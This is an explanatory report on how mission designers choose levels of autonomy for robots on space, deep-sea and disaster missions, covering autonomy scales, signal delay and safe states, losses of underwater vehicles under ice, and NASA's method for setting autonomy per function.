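# How much autonomy to give robots on space, deep-sea and disaster missions, and what it does to their operators' understanding

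## What is decided when a robot is given a level of autonomy?

Robots now work in places where people cannot safely go, such as Mars, the deep seabed and partly collapsed buildings. Mission designers must choose which decisions the robot may make alone and which a person must make. Engineers call this division the robot's level of autonomy. It also affects what operators understand about the mission, because an operator who steers a robot through a whole dive learns things about the dive that an operator who only reads a report afterwards does not.

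A small submersible with a camera, a sonar and one arm is sent to find a leaking valve on a seabed pipeline. A pilot on the ship could steer it by joystick and correct each drift in the current. The pilot could instead mark a point on a map and leave the robot to find its own way there. Or the pilot could tell it only to look for a leak, and let it decide where to search, in what order, and when to give up. The vehicle may be the same in all three cases, but the pilot and the robot divide the choices differently.

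*Levels of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces*, a January 2026 paper on robots that help people at home, describes almost the same options in a kitchen. At the lowest level, the user steers the robot with eye movements, selects an object by looking at it, and commands each action through EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity. The next level mainly changes the driving. The user looks at a landmark and the robot drives there by itself, but the user selects objects and actions much as before. At the top level, the user conveys only an intention, such as wanting a certain drink, and the robot does the driving and handling. Engineers call jobs like driving, spotting hazards, choosing a route or moving an arm "functions", and each can have its own level of autonomy.

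### Automation and autonomy

A robot has autonomy when it chooses its actions from what its sensors report, in situations for which nobody wrote a sequence of actions. An automated robot follows a fixed sequence, like a factory arm that sets parts on a conveyor belt by repeating movements engineers worked out and tested beforehand. A submersible that follows a preset track at a preset depth is automated, but it has some autonomy if it meets a fallen cable across the track and works out a way round.

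The distinction is less clear than those examples suggest. Early robot lawnmowers drove until they reached a signal wire at the edge of the lawn, turned through a random angle and drove on. They reacted to a sensor but had no map or plan, so the turn hardly counts as a decision. Later models build a map and plan a path across it.

The vocabulary adds to the confusion because researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, often use "automation" to include autonomy. *Trusted Autonomy and Cognitive Cyber Symbiosis*, from 2015, repeats a definition of automation as technology that "actively selects data, transforms information, makes decisions, or controls processes". By that definition, the submersible that finds its way round the cable is just more automated. Older papers therefore use "levels of automation" where a robot designer would now say "levels of autonomy",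 and both terms mean how one function is split between person and machine.

Autonomy in a robot is the authority and the ability to choose its own actions towards a goal that people have set, such as the leak they gave the submersible to find. *Workers expect basic social skills but limited autonomy from future robots*, an interview study of June 2026, defines autonomy by how far a robot can run its own operations "without external control", which covers ability but not authority. A robot may have software good enough to cross a boulder field alone, but it lacks the authority to do so if a mission rule forbids using that software. It is more dangerous for a robot to have permission to do something it does badly.

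### Steering and supervising

In teleoperation, a person directly controls the robot from a distance, commanding each movement. In supervisory control, a person sets the goal, watches the robot carry it out and steps in when needed, so the robot needs a computer that can make its own decisions for short periods and under restricted conditions. According to the interview study, a teleoperated robot needs someone's attention for the entire task. A delivery robot, by contrast, can take an order, work unobserved for a while and come back for the next one, which frees the supervisor's time but means the supervisor is no longer in continuous contact with the work.

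Brooks and Sheridan's *Experimental Evaluation of the Concept of Supervisory Manipulation* describes SUPERMAN, an early computer-controlled arm. It left the unpredictable parts of a task to the operator and automated the well-defined parts. One program took a nut off a bolt. The operator guided the arm to the nut and pressed a button to record the position. The arm then gripped the nut, gave it half a turn and pulled outwards. If the arm felt a force above a set threshold, the nut was still on its thread, so the arm moved back, opened its jaws and tried again. If the force stayed low, the nut was free and the program ended. Another instruction defined every recorded position relative to where the arm started, so the same program could work on any nut at any angle.

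Such an arm picks between two actions based on sensor data, but the operator foresaw both. The program is roughly on the line between automation and autonomy, and it is useful there because a person decides which nut the arm works on and when.

The operator of SUPERMAN could take over at any moment by pressing a stop button or pulling on the control arm. When the operator pulled on the control arm, it was in a different position from the working arm, and the mismatch had to be corrected, by a person or automatically, before the work could go on. Taking over therefore required extra work, even though the operator could see the robot plainly and had already decided to intervene.

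A person can trade control with the computer by handing over a whole task or taking one back. The two can also share control by working on the same task at once, as when the computer holds a submersible's depth while the pilot steers.

### The ten levels of 1978

The best-known scale of autonomy came out of undersea work. In the 1970s, human divers were reaching the limits of depth and skill, and commercial divers in the North Sea were dying at alarming rates. Many underwater jobs were different each time, so fixed automation could not do them, and nobody knew how to build a robot that could do them alone. The practical course was to add modest computer help to a teleoperated vehicle and leave the planning to a person. The Office of Naval Research sponsored Thomas Sheridan's work on this idea at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, according to a report by the Naval Ocean Systems Center,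 a US Navy laboratory that was developing a supervised arm for a free-swimming submersible.

Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978) set out ten ways to divide a decision between a person and a computer, as part of a wider review of undersea vehicles, their tasks and how people control them. Sheridan's later book, *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, explains that the scale was meant to counter a notion common at the time, when people tended to think that a system either was automated or was not. Engineers already had a 1951 list by Paul Fitts of what people do better, such as improvising and exercising judgement, and what machines do better, such as responding fast and applying force smoothly. A designer working from such a list may be led to assign each job entirely to a person or entirely to a machine, and the ten levels added a range of arrangements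 in between.

The wording has changed over the years. The table paraphrases the version in *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?* (Cummings, 2014), an essay on how to divide work between people and computers. The last column shows what changes at each level.

| Level | What the computer does | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the person chooses and acts | (starting point) |
| 2 | Lays out all the options | Choosing |
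| 3 | Cuts the options to a few | Choosing |
| 4 | Recommends one | Choosing |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the person agrees | Carrying out |
| 6 | Carries it out unless the person objects within a set time | Carrying out |
| 7 | Acts, then always tells the person | Carrying out and reporting |
| 8 | Acts, and tells the person only on request | Reporting |
| 9 | Acts, and tells the person only if it judges that it should | Reporting |
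| 10 | Decides everything and acts without regard to the person | Choosing, carrying out and reporting |

At levels 2 to 4, the computer increasingly narrows the options, but the person still chooses the action and carries it out. From level 5, the computer has a single action ready, and the levels differ in the permission it needs to proceed. At level 5 it needs the operator's approval, so the robot does nothing if the operator is silent. At level 6 it goes ahead unless the operator vetoes the action within a set time. The veto therefore has to reach the robot before that time runs out. If the operator's signal takes ten minutes to arrive and the robot waits only one, level 6 is effectively level 7.

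A robot could behave identically at levels 7, 8 and 9, closing the same valve at the same moment. The levels differ in what the operator is told about it, so this part of the scale of authority describes how much information the operator gets. These may be the most important steps on the scale for operators' understanding of their robots, and they are easy to miss if a higher number is taken to mean simply "more autonomous".

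*Trusted Autonomy and Cognitive Cyber Symbiosis* gives a different version of the top level, in which the computer selects and executes the task and decides whether to tell the human. This is close to level 9 in the table. Two engineers who agree on "level 10" could therefore still disagree about whether the robot will ever report to the operator.

Cummings reads the scale as dealing mainly with who has the authority to make the final decision, and much less with how a person and a computer might work out a problem together. That seems right, since nothing in the ten levels covers a pilot who circles a doubtful patch on the sonar image and asks the submersible for a closer look. Critics have also complained that the scale gives designers no guidance on which level to choose. Sheridan replies in his book that the scale in the 1978 report was never meant to.

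### One robot, several levels

A robot has to observe its surroundings and make sense of them before it can decide what to do. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) includes these steps in a revised model with four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. Each stage can have a high or low level of automation, independently of the others.

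The submersible may have a different level of autonomy at each stage. It may sweep the seabed with sonar and point its camera without asking anyone, which puts acquiring information near the top of the range. Its software may mark likely leaks in the pictures and have the pilot check each mark, which is a middling level for analysis. It may then recommend which valve to inspect first and leave the choice to the pilot, which is level 4 for the decision. It may drive to that valve by itself but leave the arm entirely to the pilot, so the acting stage alone includes two functions at opposite ends of the scale. No single level describes this robot. An average would be worse than no answer, because a robot that finds leaks alone and never touches a valve could have the same average as one that closes valves alone after a pilot has found the leak in murky video, and the two would go wrong in very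 different ways.

It is less clear whether the ten levels suit all four stages. Cummings reads the 2000 model as applying all ten to perception, thinking and action. *Human–Robot Interaction in Agriculture*, a 2023 review of farm robots, uses them only for deciding and acting. The narrower use is easier to defend, since it makes little sense to give a pilot a limited time to veto a sonar pulse. At the two earlier stages, the practical question is whether the pilot sees all the video or only the frames the software has flagged. Heavy filtering saves the pilot's attention, but it also leaves the pilot no chance to see a leak that the software misses.

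Parasuraman and colleagues offered the model as an objective basis for choosing which functions to automate and how far. They thought the choice important because automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". A pilot who stops steering, for example, has to monitor instead, and monitoring can go wrong in its own ways.

Later schemes, including an eight-level scale at NASA, still use separate levels for separate work, although some engineers doubt that levels belong in a requirement at all. *Toward Autonomous Clinics*, a July 2026 paper on robots in medical care, proposes that clinics report autonomy along four dimensions, because a single label hides differences between them. These dimensions only partly overlap with the four stages of 2000. One covers who sets the goals, approves high-risk actions, can override the system and remains accountable. The four stages leave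 this out, which matters because a submersible could sense, analyse, decide and act alone for a whole dive while a person on the ship still set its goal and could call it back.

### What the operator knows and how far the operator trusts

The researcher Mica Endsley first formally defined situation awareness in 1988 as perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means and foreseeing what comes next. The pilot of the submersible perceives that the picture has turned cloudy, understands that the thrusters are stirring up silt because the vehicle is too close to the bottom, and foresees that the pipeline will be out of sight in another minute. These parts can fail separately. A pilot may read every number on the screen correctly and still not understand that together they indicate a problem.

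Critics say the concept of operator awareness is circular because people blame an operator's error on a loss of awareness, then cite the error as proof of the loss. This is a fair criticism of accident reports that work backwards from the crash. An experiment can avoid the problem by testing what operators know separately from how well they perform, and then checking whether one predicts the other.

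Calibrated trust is trust that matches how reliable the robot is at the task in hand. A pilot who trusts the robot too much stops checking the marks on the video and misses the bad one, while one who trusts it too little re-steers every route by hand and gains nothing from its ability to navigate. The same submersible may be excellent at following a pipe and poor at telling a leak from a shoal of fish, so a pilot with one overall level of trust in it will be wrong about one of those tasks.

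### Required and desired autonomy

Mission designers need two more terms, required autonomy and desired autonomy. Neither has an agreed definition, so this report uses its own working definitions. Required autonomy is the least authority the robot needs for the mission to be possible and acceptably safe. Desired autonomy is the level designers would choose after weighing cost, benefit, trust, the robot's competence and human oversight.

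When the submersible is connected to the ship by cable, it may need almost no autonomy to steer, because a pilot can steer it. Its designers may still want it to hold depth and follow the pipe alone, since pilots tire and time at sea costs money. The desired level of autonomy is then higher than the required one, and how much higher is a matter of judgement. If the submersible has no cable and no other link fast enough for live steering, it has to avoid obstacles by itself. Researchers have already studied sending a robot submersible to an ocean under the ice of Jupiter's moon Europa, where the required level for navigation would be very high.

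The desired level of autonomy should not be lower than the required one. If designers are unwilling to grant the authority a mission needs, they have to change the mission, perhaps by keeping the cable or choosing a shallower site. The robot's competence also limits what is possible. If the mission requires the robot to recognise a leak alone and it cannot do so reliably, changing the level will not help, and the designers must improve the robot or find a way to have a person do it. The desired and required levels, like all levels of autonomy, apply to one function at a time. A submersible without a cable may have to navigate alone but still leave the valve untouched until someone on the ship has looked at a photograph and agreed.

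## When does a mission require the robot to decide for itself?

A robot has to decide for itself when a person's help would take so long to arrive that the robot could not safely wait for it. A robot exploring the Moon or Mars will meet situations that its standard procedures do not cover. According to *The Challenge of Autonomy* (Straube, Hoyer and colleagues, 2023), it can then either wait for a person to steer it or use its own sensor data to choose an action.

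### Comparing delay with harm

Suppose the sonar of an untethered submersible detects a rock face ahead. The warning has to reach the ship, the pilot has to understand it and choose a response, and the command has to travel back down. If the link is broken at that moment, the warning also has to wait until contact returns. The robot must make the decision on board if it has no safe state and

two-way signal delay + waiting time for contact + human decision time > time until irreversible harm.

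A safe state is a condition, such as standing still, in which the robot can wait for help without the danger increasing. The test is this report's own illustration, not an engineering standard, but NASA engineers use a quantity much like its right-hand side. Badger, Higbee and colleagues (2018), in *Spacecraft Dormancy Autonomy Analysis for a Crewed Martian Mission*, call it "time to criticality", the time between the first sign of a problem and when it critically affects operations if nobody intervenes.

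The table applies the test to six situations. The signal delays follow from distance and the speed of radio or sound. The Moon is about 384,000 kilometres away, so a radio signal takes about 2.6 seconds to get there and back. A signal takes about 3 to 22 minutes to reach Mars, although Marquez's *Unique Considerations for Human-Robotic Interaction in Human Spaceflight* gives 4 to 24. Sound travels through seawater at about 1,500 metres a second, so an acoustic signal needs 8 seconds to reach a vehicle 6,000 metres down and return. All the other times in the table are assumptions.

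| Situation | Signal, both ways | Waiting for contact | Human decision | Total | Time until harm | Who can decide in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar rover, 5 m from a drop, moving at 0.1 m/s | 2.6 s | none | 5 s | 7.6 s | 50 s | A person |
| Lunar lander, boulder seen 5 s before touchdown | 2.6 s | none | 5 s | 7.6 s | 5 s | Only the robot |
| Mars lander, 7 min from atmosphere to ground | 6–44 min | none | 5 min | 11–49 min | 7 min | Only the robot |
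| Mars rover, stuck in sand | 6–44 min | 12 h | 1 day | about 1.5 days | weeks | A person |
| Submersible at 6,000 m, rock 15 m ahead, moving at 1.5 m/s | 8 s | none | 5 s | 13 s | 10 s | Only the robot |
| Robot in rubble, radio lost, water rising | almost none | 20 min | 1 min | 21 min | 10 min | Only the robot |

Distance is a poor guide to how much autonomy a robot needs. The robot in the rubble may be fifty metres from its operator, yet it needs the authority to retreat on its own, while the stuck rover on Mars does not. The rubble robot's signal delay is negligible, and nearly all of the 21 minutes is spent restoring the link. For a robot on the Moon, the operator takes longer to respond than the signal takes to travel, so a better radio would save little time.

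Human decision time also depends on what the operator already knows. A pilot who has followed the whole dive may need five seconds, while one who looks up from another job may need several minutes to work out where the vehicle is. If giving the robot more authority leaves its operator less informed, the operator takes longer to decide, and by this test the robot then needs even more authority. Designers can also hand over decisions because they are short of operators, but the test applies when even a full team would be too slow.

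Like levels of autonomy, the test applies to each function separately. The Mars lander has to control its own seven-minute descent, but people can choose the landing site months earlier. The test shows only where a decision has to be made, and a decision made on board doesn't always require autonomy. For example, a timer that opens a parachute works on board but is only automation.

### Safe states and how long they last

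A Mars rover such as Perseverance can usually stop and wait, because the ground holds it up and it stays in place. Opportunity drove into a sand dune on the 446th Martian day of its mission, and Marquez reports that engineers took a month to work it free. They could take that long because the delay did not put the rover in greater danger.

A lander cannot stop and wait for instructions during its descent, because hovering would burn fuel that it needs for the landing. An aircraft or a drifting submersible can hold its position for a while, but doing so uses energy.

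A safe state makes the decisions a robot must take on board much simpler. The submersible in the table still has to detect the rock and stop within ten seconds, without human input. If it can hover there safely, the pilot can take ten minutes to choose a way round. The robot then needs a high degree of autonomy to spot hazards but little to choose a route, so it is far easier to build than one that must do both on its own.

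Most safe states are also temporary. Robohub's *Exploring the Moon will require rovers that can think for themselves* (2026) describes the problem at the lunar South Pole, where crater rims can block the line of sight to relay satellites. A rover that enters a shadowed crater may lose contact for the whole trip. It also cannot recharge there, and it uses battery power even when standing still. At most places on the Moon, night lasts about two Earth weeks, and near the pole only a few ridges stay lit for long. The rover can therefore wait safely for only a limited number of hours. If contact will not return in that time, the rover has to be able to find its own way back to sunlight.

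The same article describes CADRE, three small NASA rovers that will elect a leader, divide up the mapping of a patch of ground and change the plan together when one runs low on charge. As of September 2026, NASA planned to launch them late that year. They will work for about two weeks on the side of the Moon that faces Earth. The signal delay there would not by itself stop people from steering them, so their autonomy seems to be a choice rather than a necessity. Robohub argues for it mainly on economic grounds, saying that an operation people must watch constantly from Earth will not easily grow into an industry.

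### Steering through a delay

People can steer a vehicle despite a delay if they change how they do it. A pilot who turns left and sees nothing happen is tempted to turn further. By the time the first turn shows on screen, the vehicle has made both. Pilots can avoid this by using what engineers call "move and wait", which means making a short move, stopping, and waiting to see the result before making the next one.

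The strategy works, but the waiting adds up. A job of 20 moves of five seconds each takes 100 seconds with no delay, 260 seconds with an 8-second wait after each move, and just over two hours with the shortest two-way delay to Mars. The vehicle must also be able to stay safely in place between moves, but a submersible in a strong current drifts while it waits.

William Verplank, who wrote the 1978 ten-level scale with Sheridan, looked for a way to reduce the waiting. In *Display Aids for Remote Control of Untethered Undersea Vehicles*, he considered a submersible about 5,000 feet (1,500 metres) from its ship, so sound took one second each way. The link could carry only about 10,000 bits a second, so a coarse picture of 80,000 bits took 8 seconds to send and another second to arrive. The pilot's response took one more second to travel back, reaching the vehicle at least 10 seconds after its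 camera had taken the picture.

Verplank's answer was a predictor display. The computer on the ship calculated where the pilot's joystick commands should have moved the vehicle and drew a small square there on top of the old picture. The square moved as soon as the pilot moved the stick. A second, stationary symbol marked where the next picture would come from, because without it pilots became confused about how the view would change.

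Verplank tested the predictor in a computer simulation in which the operator had to follow two straight ridges across rough ground. Without the predictor, the operator had to go extremely slowly to keep track of a ridge, and one ridge took about five minutes and 40 pictures. With it, the vehicle moved almost continuously and covered both ridges in three minutes, using 23 pictures. Verplank concluded that manual control under these conditions "is not feasible" without such an aid.

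He also found, unexpectedly, that sending a picture only when the operator asked for one helped. When pictures came every 8 seconds, an operator who made a short move often received a picture taken before the move finished and had to wait for another. Pictures on request suited the move-and-wait strategy better. Operators took about as long to complete the course but needed only a third to a half as many pictures.

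Verplank called the results preliminary. The simulated vehicle obeyed its commands perfectly, and there was no current. A real current would push the vehicle away from the position marked by the square on the screen, so the pilot would be steering from the wrong position. Verplank suggested correcting the prediction with position data from acoustic beacons and estimating the current from the error. Even a perfect predictor would show only where the vehicle is, not a rock that was outside the last picture. A better display can therefore reduce the autonomy a submersible needs for steering, but the vehicle may still need to detect obstacles by itself.

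### With and without a cable

A cable removes the problem that Verplank was trying to solve, because the pilot sees live video and the vehicle responds almost at once. But it limits the vehicle's range and can snag, a risk that operators at Fukushima also had to manage. Range matters most beneath an ice shelf, the floating edge of a continental ice sheet. *Eliciting Expert Judgment on the Probability of Loss of an AUV* (Brito, Griffiths and Trembranis, 2008) estimated that a tethered vehicle might rescue another vehicle stranded up to a few hundred metres in from the ice front. An untethered autonomous underwater vehicle (AUV) can travel tens of kilometres beyond that point.

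In open water, an AUV has two reasonable safe states: it can rise to the surface or, if the pressure there would not crush it, sink to the seabed. It can signal its position from either. Being able to wait and signal its position helped save Autosub3, a large AUV belonging to Britain's National Oceanography Centre, after a faulty navigation sensor sent it the wrong way in the Celtic Sea. It hit the bottom and became tangled in a discarded fishing net. According to the centre's *Loss and return of Autosub 3*, the team estimated its position from its emergency beacon but ran short of time and left it there. Another ship collected it a few weeks later, and it was repaired and ready for work within two months of the accident.

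Neither safe state is certain to work. The National Oceanography Centre's *Muddy Nose* describes how an earlier vehicle, Autosub2, ploughed a furrow through soft sediment during a trial because its altimeter was faulty. So much mud collected in its nose that it was too heavy to rise even after dropping its emergency weight. In both accidents, the vehicle had the authority to avoid the seabed but was working from a wrong measurement. The delay-and-harm test depends on somebody or something noticing the trouble, and more authority would not have helped either vehicle notice it.

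An operator's authority to end a dive can be just as useless when contact is lost. When the deep-diving vehicle Nereus stopped responding, its operators tried to reach it by sound for the rest of the dive. According to a timeline presented to UNOLS, an organisation of American oceanographic laboratories, they sent the abort code "numerous times" and manoeuvred the ship to improve reception. More than twelve hours after the attempts began, the crew saw debris on the surface and recovered pieces of the vehicle.

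### The loss of Autosub2

A robot under ice cannot surface, though under sea ice this may still be manageable. In 1996 the AUV Theseus travelled 175 kilometres under the ice north of Canada. On the way back it failed to find one of its homing beacons, and its fault-control software made it park beneath the ice (Marine Technology Magazine, 2016). Parking was sensible because sea ice is thin enough for people to break or cut through.

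An ice shelf is typically 180 metres thick at its seaward edge, and Brito and colleagues put the chance of recovering a vehicle stranded beneath one at almost zero. A team that knew the vehicle's exact position could drill down to it with hot water, but only at great expense. Stopping there to wait for rescue therefore gains nothing.

Autosub2 went under the Fimbulisen ice shelf in Antarctica in February 2005. On its successful first mission, it travelled about 25 kilometres in and, according to Marine Technology News' *AUVs Under Ice*, produced the first image of the shape of an ice shelf's underside. On the next mission, on 16 February, it stopped beneath 250 metres of ice, about 15 kilometres from the open sea (Griffiths and Trembanis, 2007, *Eliciting Expert Judgement for the Probability of AUV Loss*). Its emergency beacon was working. The National Oceanography Centre's *Missing in Action*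 says the team had a "pinpoint location" for the vehicle but no way to reach it.

The operators therefore had excellent information but could not act on it. In the test's terms, the wait for help had become unlimited. Any decision that might have saved Autosub2 had to be made on board or before the dive.

It is unclear whether any decision on board would have saved Autosub2. The inquiry could not examine the vehicle, so it had to weigh possible causes. Strutt (2006), in *Report of the inquiry into the loss of Autosub2 under the Fimbulisen*, judged an abort command and a loss of power equally likely. If the vehicle aborted, it may have risen as it would in open water, where it could wait at the surface for a ship, and ended up against the ice. Software that distinguished open water from ice cover might have helped in that case, but no amount of autonomy would have helped if the power failed.

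The inquiry's analysis of root causes supports the same conclusion. It gave a 52 per cent probability to a fault introduced in manufacture or assembly and 25 per cent to maintenance, against 14 per cent for design and 7 per cent for operations. It advised paying attention to electrical connectors and wiring. It also called the lack of any formal procedure for assessing technical risk a major management weakness.

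### A number for the risk

By 2008 only two autonomous underwater vehicles had attempted missions under an ice shelf. One disappeared on its first mission and the other, Autosub2, on its second. Autosub3 was due to go under the Pine Island Glacier in Antarctica in early 2009, and somebody had to decide whether the risk was acceptable with almost no statistics to go on.

The team had a record of 63 faults and incidents from Autosub3's earlier missions, none of which had destroyed it. Brito and colleagues asked ten outside experts how likely each fault would have been to cause the vehicle's loss in open water, in coastal water, under sea ice and under an ice shelf. Eight experts answered that question directly, and *Risk Analysis for Autonomous Underwater Vehicle Operations in Extreme Environments* (Brito, Griffiths and Challenor, 2010) bases its risk model on their answers. The experts also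 rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 5, and the 2008 report used these ratings as weights when averaging the answers.

In one of the incidents, the vehicle failed to home on its beacon and headed off uncontrolled until someone stopped the mission with an acoustic command. The weighted average estimate of the probability of loss from this fault was 2 per cent in open water, 5 per cent in coastal water, 15 per cent under sea ice and 48 per cent under an ice shelf. The estimates differ because the chance that people can find and recover the vehicle depends on where the fault occurs.

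Across the whole list of faults, the median probability of loss was 1.8 per cent in open water and 17 per cent under an ice shelf. The average probability was above 30 per cent for 41 per cent of the faults under an ice shelf, but for none of them in open water.

The team then needed to turn judgements about single faults into a risk for a whole mission. It adapted the Kaplan-Meier estimator, a statistical method for working out what share of a group survives beyond a given time or distance. A later paper, *A Bayesian Approach for Predicting Risk of Autonomous Underwater Vehicle Loss*, gives the formula. The probability S(r) that the vehicle survives to distance r is

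S(r) = ∏ (1 − Pᵢ / nᵢ),

multiplied over every fault i that appeared before that distance. Pᵢ is the experts' probability that the fault leads to loss, and nᵢ is the number of cases in the record still running at the distance where the fault appeared. Suppose the homing fault appeared when 20 cases were still running. Under an ice shelf, it would reduce the estimated survival by 0.48 / 20, or 2.4 per cent. In open water, it would take off about 0.1 per cent.

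The 2008 report for the Pine Island campaign estimated a 10 per cent chance of losing Autosub3 on the minimum set of missions, or 17 per cent if 30 kilometres of sea ice lay in front of the glacier. For the full set that the scientists wanted, the chance was 20 per cent, or 23 per cent with the sea ice. The vehicle's owner accepted the risk in all four cases.

These estimates already assumed that before each mission the vehicle would run for 28 to 48 kilometres, depending on the plan, in an area where the team could recover it if a fault appeared early. This precaution reduces the risk without giving the robot any new authority, and it is probably cheaper than software that can cope with every fault under the ice.

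The numbers are less exact than they look. For the homing fault under an ice shelf, individual answers ranged from 1 to 90 per cent, and the report divides the experts into optimists and pessimists and warns against relying on an average of the two. Oddly, the accepted risk also equals the estimated risk in all four cases. Griffiths and Trembanis had described a process in which the owner first sets an acceptable risk, based on the vehicle's cost and their own appetite for risk, and then compares the estimate with it. The matches suggest that the owner looked at the estimates and agreed to them. That is still an improvement on 2005, because the owner knew roughly what the scientists were asking for.

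The model supported the decision to send Autosub3 under the glacier in 2009 and again in 2013. The Bayesian paper extended it to different kinds of sea ice and support ships, because an AUV is in more danger when its support ship is a poor icebreaker. How much autonomy a vehicle needs depends partly on whether a ship could reach and recover it.

### Under the ice in 2025 and 2026

AUVs still disappear. In 2022 the University of Gothenburg programmed its vehicle Ran to scan the underside of the Dotson ice shelf in West Antarctica. The university's *A whole new view on glacier melting in Antarctica* reports that Ran covered more than 1,000 kilometres over 27 days and returned with the first detailed maps of a glacier's underside. Ran went back in 2024 and vanished without a trace. It was one of only three such vehicles in research use worldwide, according to the university's *Underwater vehicle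 gone missing under a glacier*.

The university decided to buy a replacement, Ran II, which is due for delivery in the winter of 2026/2027, according to the University of Gothenburg's *Replacement for lost AUV Ran is on its way*. A large donation and the insurance money are paying for it, according to the manufacturer Kongsberg's announcement, *New HUGIN for the University of Gothenburg to Replace “Ran”*. If a vehicle on a mission like this can't rescue itself, its owner realistically has to be able to afford to lose it.

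Other teams try to stay in contact with their vehicles. The British-led GIANT project set out in the summer of 2026 to map the underwater face of a Greenland glacier with several AUVs working in formation. *Sonardyne USBL Systems Set Sail on Glacier Climate Mission* (Marine Technology News, 2026) reports that acoustic positioning systems on the research ship and a smaller boat would track the vehicles and control the formation. The smaller boat gives the team a second place to listen and send commands from, which should help near an ice face. This arrangement suits work in front of a glacier but would be much harder to maintain deep beneath one.

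Communicating through the ice would shorten the wait for contact. *Researchers tune into Arctic under-ice sounds and test through-ice communication* (Gaines, 2026) describes a test by MIT Lincoln Laboratory of a prototype modem that sends data magnetically through the ice of an Arctic lagoon. This is an early step, since lagoon ice is much thinner than 250 metres of ice shelf. A good link would not have freed Autosub2, whose position the team already knew, but it might let operators correct a vehicle that could still move.

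### Spacecraft with nobody on board

A spacecraft built for people can become a robot that nobody can reach once its crew leaves. On the Mars mission that Badger and colleagues studied, the ship that brings the crew waits in orbit around Mars while the astronauts work on the surface. Spacecraft and habitats for such missions would be empty most of the time. Engineers call these empty periods "dormancy", which is misleading because most of the ship's systems keep working as before.

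The crew's absence changes the delay-and-harm test in two ways. Some faults become less urgent, since a life-support system that fails while nobody is breathing the air may be left for weeks before it is repaired. But help also becomes slower, because nobody is aboard to find a leak and close a valve, which an astronaut could do in minutes. Communication with Mars also stops about every two years, when the Sun comes between Mars and Earth.

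The International Space Station sends all its sensor data to the ground, where controllers do nearly all the analysis. Its crew commonly takes samples and readings by hand, and responses to leaks and emergencies rely heavily on both groups. A spacecraft around Mars could not rely on controllers in this way because its link to Earth would be too slow and too narrow. According to Badger and colleagues, the two strongest reasons for autonomy are controllers' reduced situation awareness, caused by delay and low bandwidth, and time to criticality, which is how soon a fault becomes critical. They concluded that the spacecraft needs an onboard manager, a program that can assess the state of all its systems together, plan a response to a fault and issue the commands to carry it out.

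Some of their other proposals would simplify what that program has to do. Simpler connections between systems would limit how far a fault can spread, and sturdier materials would lengthen the time before it becomes critical. Designers could fit motors to all the valves, or have one robot arm turn several of them. A robot that carries sensors from place to place might replace many fixed ones. Designers could also leave some repairs until the crew returns, though the astronauts may then have to do them in spacesuits. If nothing in a compartment needs air, it can stay airless for months after a leak, and the ship only has to close the hatch.

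## How do designers choose the level they want for each function?

A mission's requirements rarely determine the level of autonomy for every function. People have weeks to free a rover stuck in sand on Mars, so the rover does not need to free itself, but its designers might still want it to. Designers have to choose a level between the least the mission requires and the most the robot can manage.

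NASA engineers faced this choice in the early 2000s with the Orbital Space Plane, a planned vehicle that would have to launch, meet its target in orbit and land without human help in some emergencies. *Methods for Determining the Level of Autonomy to Design into a Human Spaceflight Vehicle* (Proud, Hart and Mrozinski, 2003) describes the method they devised. They had searched the literature for an existing method, but found mainly tests of how intelligent a finished system was and an assumption that every system should aim for complete autonomy. Neither helps designers decide how autonomous to make each part of a system.

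### Placing a function on the scale

The designers first split the flight software into functions and class each one as observe, orient, decide or act. Observing means gathering and filtering data, orienting means analysing the data and working out the options, deciding means ranking the options, and acting means carrying one out. The US Air Force colonel John Boyd had used these names in his model of how fighter pilots make decisions, and they closely match the four stages of Parasuraman and colleagues.

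Each class has its own eight-level scale, which the table paraphrases.

| Level | Observe | Orient | Decide | Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Person gathers and monitors all data | Person does all the analysis | Person ranks the options unaided | Only a person can act |
| 2 | Person leads, computer is the backup | Person leads, computer is the backup | Person ranks, with the computer as a tool | Person leads, computer is the backup |
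| 3 | Computer shows all data unfiltered | Computer analyses with a person as backup; person interprets | Both rank; the person's ranking prevails | Computer acts if a person approves |
| 4 | Computer shows all data and highlights what is relevant | Computer analyses; person interprets | Both rank; the computer's ranking prevails | Computer acts unless a person vetoes within a fixed time |
| 5 | Computer shows only filtered data | Computer interprets, person is the backup | Computer ranks and shows all results and reasons | As level 4, but the time depends on the situation |
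| 6 | Computer filters and prioritises what it shows | Computer interprets and shows all results | Computer shows a shorter list, with reasons | Computer acts and informs; person can override afterwards |
| 7 | Computer shows only that it is working | Computer shows results only in certain situations | Computer shows a shorter list, without reasons | As level 6, but the computer informs only if the situation requires it |
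| 8 | Computer shows nothing | Computer shows nothing | Computer shows nothing | Computer acts and allows no intervention |

At levels 1 and 2 the person does most of the work. At levels 3 to 5 the person and the computer work together, and from level 6 the computer works independently. In the first three columns, the levels differ mostly in what the person gets to see, as they do near the top of the 1978 scale. For example, a computer that ranks the options by itself is at level 6 if it shows its reasons and at level 7 if it does not.

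The same level number means different things for different functions. Proud and colleagues warn that a 5 for acting does not bring the same costs or training needs as a 5 for orienting.

### A trust limit and a cost/benefit limit

To find a level for a function, people who design, program and operate the system answer 35 questions about it, most of them on a five-point scale from high to low. The engineers took the idea for the questionnaire from the Cooper-Harper scale, which test pilots use to rate how well an aircraft handles.

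Their first version combined all the answers into one number. They then realised that this mixed up trust with value for money, because people may distrust a function that would be cheap to automate, or trust one that is not worth paying to automate. The revised version gives two numbers. The trust limit is the highest level at which people would trust the function, and the cost/benefit limit is the level with the best balance of costs and benefits.

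Several of the trust questions concern how well a person can understand the function. For example, most people can follow if-then rules but not how a neural network reaches its answer. The designers also judge how much a person must understand to know when to override the computer, and whether that person could then find a better answer. A separate yes-or-no question is whether the function needs an override at all. If it does, the designers cannot choose a level that does not allow one.

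One example on the form is choosing a landing site after an engine problem during a Shuttle launch. The data show that an engine will shut down in 20 seconds, and the computer recommends landing at Morón in Spain. But it has not allowed for the engine's thrust during those 20 seconds, or for the secondary engines firing afterwards. A person who knows about both can see that Zaragoza is the better choice. Twenty seconds later, the computer changes its recommendation to Zaragoza. If people often have to work out what the computer "really meant" in this way, the function is harder to automate.

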